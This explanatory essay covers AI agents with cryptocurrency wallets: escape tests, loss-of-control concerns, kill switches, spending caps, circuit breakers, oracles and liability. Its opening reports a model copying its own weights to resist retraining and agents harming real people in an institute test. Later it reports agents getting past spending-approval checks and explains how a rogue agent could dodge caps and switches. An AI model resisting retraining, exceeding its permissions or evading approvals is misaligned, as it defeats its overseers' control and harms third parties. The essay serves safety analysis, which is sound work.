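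Researchers have seen AI models attempt to escape human control in staged tests. Air and colleagues cite one test in which researchers first trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials. The rate in the comparison trials was 0.5%, so the behavior depended heavily on the setup.

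An accident at AISI is more revealing about control. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems. The institute had run a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times with several models, giving them access to the open internet and turning off some safety filters. Some of the agents had carried out sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. The agents had plenty of intelligence autonomy but little execution autonomy, since the institute could still cut them off. The quick response is only partly reassuring, because it depended on somebody noticing, and an anonymous agent on scattered machines might have no operator watching.

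### Comparison with mainstream concern

Loss of control is a standard topic in AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might gradually hand over control, or AI systems might undermine it. The relevant abilities include evading oversight, persuading people, conducting cyberattacks, and earning or seizing money and computing power. According to the statement, AI systems are not yet capable enough for a loss of control, and the replication tests are early evidence about some of the abilities involved.

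Like other safety researchers, Marino and Juels distinguish between a developer who specifies a goal badly and a system that learns the wrong goal in training. In their example of a badly specified goal, an agent told to get as many reposts as possible on X learns that abusive posts work best. They expect cryptocurrency to become a common target for such shortcuts, because money helps with almost any objective. For the same reason, a system with a different aim might seek money as an intermediate goal. They want developers to test agents for dangerous capabilities before giving them wallets.

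Juels differs from much safety research mainly in emphasis. Much of that research examines whether a model's training worked, what the tests found, and whether its developer can monitor it and intervene. This is most useful when a responsible company is in charge, and Juels is more concerned with settings where nobody is. One question in the survey he co-edited is how anyone could detect and shut down a UAA on infrastructure where "no single party has the authority or ability to intervene".

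This difference is shrinking. The 2026 Singapore statement makes society's resilience to AI failures a separate priority, and warns that people may deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Casper and Mindermann cite the projects Conway and Moltbook as signs that existing agents can pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy, even earning cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They report "credible fears" that some AI systems could soon behave like an invasive species online. This closely resembles Juels's warnings, although earning some money towards running costs is much easier than surviving a determined effort to shut an agent down.

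Some developers have given self-replication a smaller role in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that in 2026 Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger one level of stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. The companies may have good reasons, but these changes strengthen the case for also considering safeguards from outside the developer.

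### Google DeepMind on agent economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper largely from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They ask whether people designed such an economy or it emerged without a plan, and how permeable it is, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. Without a change of course, they expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident.

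Tomašev and colleagues' main example of the danger is the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often can't supervise them live and need to set guardrails beforehand. One option is a special currency for agents, with some human oversight wherever they exchange it for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues don't propose sealing off the agents' economy completely, because agents that couldn't affect the outside world would be useless.

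They worry more about unstable markets and inequality than about one agent that nobody can stop. They see blockchains as largely helpful, for instance in recording which agents deserve credit for a piece of work. But they face a problem much like the one in the survey. No single actor decides how permeable the economy is, so changing it requires many parties to cooperate. Cryptocurrency makes that harder, because a special currency would do little to contain an agent that could pay for a server in Bitcoin instead.

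### Would better alignment solve the problem?

Some critics think AI risks are overblown or can be solved by alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. Marino and Juels don't answer these critics in detail. Qu and colleagues do, arguing that good alignment can make an agent much less likely to turn to crime for profit but can't rule it out. Over a long deployment, an agent will meet situations unlike those in its training, and may repeatedly find that illegal work pays better.

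Alignment could do a lot to prevent UAAs that arise by escaping, since an agent that shares its operator's aims has little reason to leave. It does much less to prevent UAAs that are released deliberately, because an agent told to make money and stay online whatever happens does what its owner intended by obeying. Models that refuse such instructions offer some protection, but Air and colleagues point out that anyone with a freely downloadable model can remove its safety training.

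The sceptics have a stronger case about the present. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and think this is partly because it is hard for an agent to earn enough money to keep running. They argue that even a few could matter, as early botnets (networks of hijacked computers under one person's command) did. Police have disabled many botnets by seizing the servers that controlled them, but that method would fail against the copies that Air and colleagues describe, because each one carries its own model and needs no central server.

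## Off switches, spending limits and other safeguards

A smart contract has no central server for the police to seize, so most of the safeguards that Juels and his co-authors propose have to be built into the contract, the wallet or the oracle beforehand.

The most obvious safeguard is a kill switch, a function that lets an authorised party stop a contract. But it conflicts with the reason for using a smart contract. In the concert-insurance example, the organiser trusts the contract because the insurer can't stop it from paying. An insurer with a kill switch could stop the contract when it started raining to avoid paying.

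### Who holds the kill switch?

Juels worked on this problem long before he warned about agents with wallets. *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2016) points out that when people cancel an ordinary contract, the courts stop enforcing it. A smart contract doesn't need a court to enforce it, so it keeps paying even after people cancel it.

Contract law recognises three ways to undo an agreement. One party may have reserved the right to cancel, all the parties may agree to cancel, or a court may order it, for instance because of fraud. Marino and Juels set standards for building each into a smart contract. The contract needs an off switch that halts the payments. Depending on the case, only the party with the right to cancel, all the parties together or the court can use it. The contract must also pay automatically for work already done. If the right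 to cancel has conditions, such as a fee, the contract must check that they have been met. Marino and Juels set similar standards for changing a single term.

Marino and Juels then tried this on Ethereum. A contract there can check which account is calling it, so it can ignore a stop command from anyone except the holder of the switch. To stop, it could use a built-in function called selfdestruct, which deleted its code and sent its remaining money to a chosen account. Or it could have a setting that disables all its other functions and cannot be undone.

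Such a design is easy to get wrong. In the paper's sample code, the court can cancel the contract only after one party has proposed a payment for the work done so far and the other has approved it. Either party could therefore block a court order by doing nothing, although the paper's standard is that neither may jeopardise the court's power.

Seneviratne (2024) explains in *The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"* that Ethereum has no external mechanism for stopping a contract, so the developer has to build one in. One option is the selfdestruct command, but by 2024 its future was uncertain because of a proposal to remove it. Alternatives include a pause function and an upgradeable contract, in which a permanent front end passes requests to a replaceable program.

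Any such switch is a target for thieves. A thief with the key to a pause function could freeze everybody's money, and one who controlled the upgrades could install code that paid the thief. Seneviratne notes that users may also fear misuse by the rightful holder. Dividing control among several people, or putting the decision to a community vote, reduces both risks but makes it harder to act quickly in an emergency.

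In their 2025 paper, Marino and Juels call for research on kill switches for contracts that AI agents deploy. They want to limit the switches to agents because they expect the blockchain community to resist anything broader. But on a pseudonymous ledger it is hard to tell which contracts agents have written. A malicious deployer, or an agent trying to keep its contract running, also has no reason to include a switch.

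Kill switches are therefore most useful against accidents. A developer could let an agent publish contracts only through a tool that adds a kill switch to each one, and keep the key to the switch. If the agent then published a faulty contract or a pyramid scheme, the developer could shut the contract down, unless the agent had found another way to publish it.

The European Union has tried to require something similar by law. In June 2023, negotiators agreed on the Data Act despite protests from the blockchain industry, as CoinDesk reported in *EU’s Controversial Smart Contract Kill-Switch Rules Finalized by Negotiators* (2023). The Act requires a safe way to end or interrupt smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, so it would not cover a pyramid scheme. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a later package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus would remove the requirement.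 The amendments to the Act were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

### Tests before release

Marino and Juels want developers to test what an agent would do with cryptocurrency before giving it any. The tests would check whether it creates scam contracts, disguises its payments or buys things on the dark web, and whether having money helps it gain other dangerous abilities. They also want developers to test agents that aren't meant to have wallets, in case those agents can learn to use cryptocurrency on their own. The Alibaba agent that started mining without instructions is a good reason to do so.

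The best recent data are on a simpler question, whether agents spend their owners' money sensibly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 AI models 80 purchasing tasks with simulated sellers, some dishonest, and had the models pay in real USDC. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. But nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once. When a seller demanded a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases.

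A developer also can't judge a model by the company that made it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine.

The sums were tiny. In one task, Sonnet 5.5 failed because it paid a tenth of a cent twice for the same company filing. Opus 5.5 refused the second charge, bought the filing from a more expensive seller and passed, although it spent $0.022 in total and Sonnet spent $0.013. The benchmark is therefore more a test of whether agents resist dishonest charges than of whether they save money. Each model attempted each task only once. Chen and colleagues also work for the company that runs the gateway used in the tests.

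More importantly, the benchmark tests whether agents become victims of fraud, while Marino and Juels are at least as worried about agents that commit it. A model that checks every receipt could be just as careful when running a scam, and would probably support itself more easily.

Of the 141 successful scams, 112 were repeat charges or prices above the advertised rate. An ordinary program could block both without a better model by comparing each request with past receipts and the price list. Chen and colleagues recommend such checks before payment.

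### Spending caps and shared signatures

Allen and colleagues argue that a bad reputation comes too late to restrain an agent, because the harm has already happened. They therefore favour limits set in advance, such as a cap on an agent's spending and a limit on how many transactions it can make in a given period.

In a hypothetical example, an agent's wallet holds $10,000, the agent can spend at most $100 a day, and the owner reviews the account once a week. The agent can lose at most $700 between reviews. Without the cap, it could lose the full $10,000 in a single payment. But if the agent spends $20 on publishing a pyramid scheme and 500 strangers each pay $100 into it, they have put $50,000 at risk. The cap doesn't protect them, because it limits only what leaves the agent's wallet.

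A cap thus protects the owner much better than it protects anyone else. Owners have an obvious reason to set one, but little reason to pay for safeguards that mainly benefit strangers. The agent could also get around a cap by sending the scheme's proceeds to a second wallet without one.

Marino and Juels also list multi-signature wallets, which release money only when several key holders approve. An agent might make small payments alone but need a second signature for anything over $100. The second signer could be a person or a more trusted AI agent. An AI signer can keep up with the volume of payments, but Allen and colleagues note that different models tend to fail in similar ways, so a trick that fools the first agent may also fool the second.

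A human approver is more independent, but only if the agent can't avoid asking for approval. In *I-HITL* (October 2026), Juels and colleagues found that agents often got past an approval check on spending limits, and they proposed a stronger check.

### Stopping harm in progress

A circuit breaker automatically suspends an agent's permissions when its behaviour looks abnormal. Allen and colleagues compare it to the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange during extreme price swings. If an agent that usually makes ten payments a day suddenly attempts 500, the breaker could stop it within seconds, while a weekly review might not catch the problem for six days.

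Deciding what counts as abnormal is difficult. A sensitive breaker might stop a properly functioning trading agent during a market crash, when its owner most needs it to act, while a less sensitive one would miss an agent that stole a little every day. The breaker must also be able to suspend the agent's permissions. This is possible in a wallet designed for the purpose or at an exchange, but not when the agent has sole control of an ordinary wallet.

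In 2024, Juels told CoinDesk that guardrails in Chainlink's system for moving assets between blockchains could limit what a malicious agent could do. He also asked whether such systems needed to detect "rogue AI activity" as well as suspicious behaviour by people, and said he was starting to give the problem a fair amount of attention.

Marino and Juels later proposed that wallet companies and exchanges monitor the accounts of known agents and search other transactions for patterns that suggest an agent is behind them. Existing fraud-detection systems could do some of this. Detection helps only if someone can then intervene, as stablecoin issuers can. Allen and colleagues report that Circle and Tether, the issuers of USDC and USDT, freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. Marino and Juels suggest that platforms with such powers could also hold unusual payments until a person approves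 them, perhaps with a biometric check on a phone.

A freeze can't recover money the agent has already spent in another currency. For that, Marino and Juels suggest studying reversible transactions, which the crypto industry has debated for years. Supporters say reversible tokens would be optional and clearly marked as such, according to the news site Forkast. Critics reply that the panel members who decide on reversals could collude. A buyer might also take the goods and then ask for the money back.

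### Oracles that refuse harmful requests

A rogue contract that depends on events in the outside world can't pay without an oracle, so the oracle is a natural place to stop it. In his Blockworks column, Juels called for "guardrails in oracles" and for interventions by the blockchain community. The survey he co-edited develops the first idea with an oracle that uses a language model to answer queries from contracts and would refuse when the risk of abuse looked high.

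To judge that risk, the oracle needs information about how the contract will use the answer. Checking whether the news mentions a red balloon is not suspicious, and a question about vandalism at the Washington Monument might come from an insurance contract that pays for repairs. But the insurance contract pays the monument's owner, while the rogue contract pays whoever committed to the phrase "red balloon" in advance. Allen and colleagues therefore propose showing the oracle the contract's code along with its question.

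They name two weaknesses. First, the oracle will sometimes judge wrongly, refusing an honest contract or approving a harmful one. Seeing the code should help, but an author who expects the check has good reason to disguise the contract's purpose. Second, somebody could set up a rival oracle with no safeguards, and criminals could use it instead if it were reliable and hard to shut down.

However, the rival's customers would have to trust it. A criminal who has carried out a job depends on the oracle to report it truthfully, and an anonymous new service has no record of doing so. Refusals by the established oracles could therefore make rogue contracts considerably harder to run, even if they couldn't prevent them. Such refusals are most likely to work if a few well-known companies supply most of the market.

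Chainlink would be one of those companies. Juels told CoinDesk that writing *The Oracle* had led him and his Chainlink colleagues to think about oracles as "gatekeepers" to the new financial system. A company that can refuse a murder bounty can also refuse a lawful contract, by mistake, under government pressure or for commercial reasons, and people adopted smart contracts partly to avoid depending on such companies. Juels's proposal would need a way to appeal against refusals, preferably to someone other than the oracle company.

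For honest contracts, Juels and Moroney propose three kinds of authentication to protect the concert promoter Alice from unexpected model updates and deceitful customers. Alice's contract would identify the exact model it relies on, so that an update couldn't quietly change her refund policy. It would accept links to trusted weather and airline sites instead of free-form requests, which gives customers fewer chances to slip in instructions. It would also ask users for credentials or a payment to limit abuse.

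The first two measures would help a rogue contract just as much, because its creator also needs a model that won't change and news that claimants can't fake. Only checks on users would deter criminals, and a rogue contract would omit them. Better oracles for honest business could therefore make criminal contracts more reliable, unless those oracles also refuse harmful requests.

### Who is the operator?

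If all these measures fail, victims and prosecutors need somebody to hold responsible. In the United States, the difficulty of finding somebody begins with 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency. It treated businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. Allen and colleagues explain that regulation has therefore focused on the points where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that keeps its own keys and pays other agents directly may never reach one of those points.

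In 2019 FinCEN extended the category to mixers, services that pool many people's payments to hide where each came from. This extension was the legal basis for the US prosecution of Roman Storm over the mixer Tornado Cash. According to the survey, the argument depended on whether somebody had kept working to run the service, not on who first wrote its unchangeable contracts.

An agent complicates that test because it can run a service itself. Suppose an owner tells an agent to make money, and the agent then pays for, launches and maintains a mixer. Allen and colleagues ask, "who is the operator?" The owner hasn't operated anything in the ordinary sense, and the agent isn't a person who can be prosecuted.

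A workable approach for most agents is to treat them as their owners' tools. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) takes this view, holding that the legal principal remains a person or an institution even when software does the work. Owners then have a reason to set limits that protect other people, which a spending cap alone doesn't do.

An unstoppable autonomous agent may have no owner anyone can find. Allen and colleagues mention proposals to give blockchain systems legal personality, so that a court could rule against the system itself. But the court would have trouble collecting damages from a wallet whose key only the agent holds. Requiring agents to deposit money in advance might help, though an agent built to avoid the law wouldn't do so voluntarily.

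### Blockchains as a means of control

Some people see the technology that worries Juels as part of the solution. Tricia Wang leads the Advanced AI Society, which wants agents to prove they have permission for their actions and to keep records they can't falsify. The group calls this "proof of control". Roberts (2026) reports in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* that Wang argues people can't supervise agents that make trillions of transactions, so machines must do it. She doesn't want to rely on AI companies to supervise their own agents, or on a single outside evaluator. A shared ledger would let many parties check the records.

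Roberts acknowledges that the proposal could look self-serving, since the group includes many people from the blockchain industry. But the group's advisers include the security expert Bruce Schneier, and the Linux Foundation, a long-established supporter of open-source software, hosts the first version of its standard. Their involvement suggests that serious people find the idea worth pursuing, though it isn't evidence that the standard can restrain a misbehaving agent.

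Gong makes a similar case for what he calls "bounded autonomy". He argues that agents become economically useful when people can safely delegate more to them, which requires wallets that enforce an owner's policies and records of who authorised each payment. Blockchains can provide both, though Gong doesn't think all finance should move onto them.

Allen and colleagues describe a way to inspect an agent whose developer wants to keep its code secret. A language model examines the code inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip, and scores its safety. The score is tied to a digital fingerprint of the code, so anyone dealing with the agent can check that it is running the version the model examined. Nobody yet knows how reliably such an audit would catch code designed to fool it. The survey also cautions that decentralisation doesn't in itself strengthen the training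 and guardrails that currently keep agents from misbehaving.

The case for using blockchains to control agents is strongest for simple rules. If an owner writes a spending cap into a contract, the same immutability that prevents police from deleting a pyramid scheme prevents the agent from rewriting the cap. Any procedure for raising the cap is the weak point. Proof of control restrains an agent only where others insist on seeing it. If the main exchanges and hosting companies required it, an agent without an accountable owner would find it much harder to trade or rent a server, but it could still deal with anyone who didn't ask for proof.
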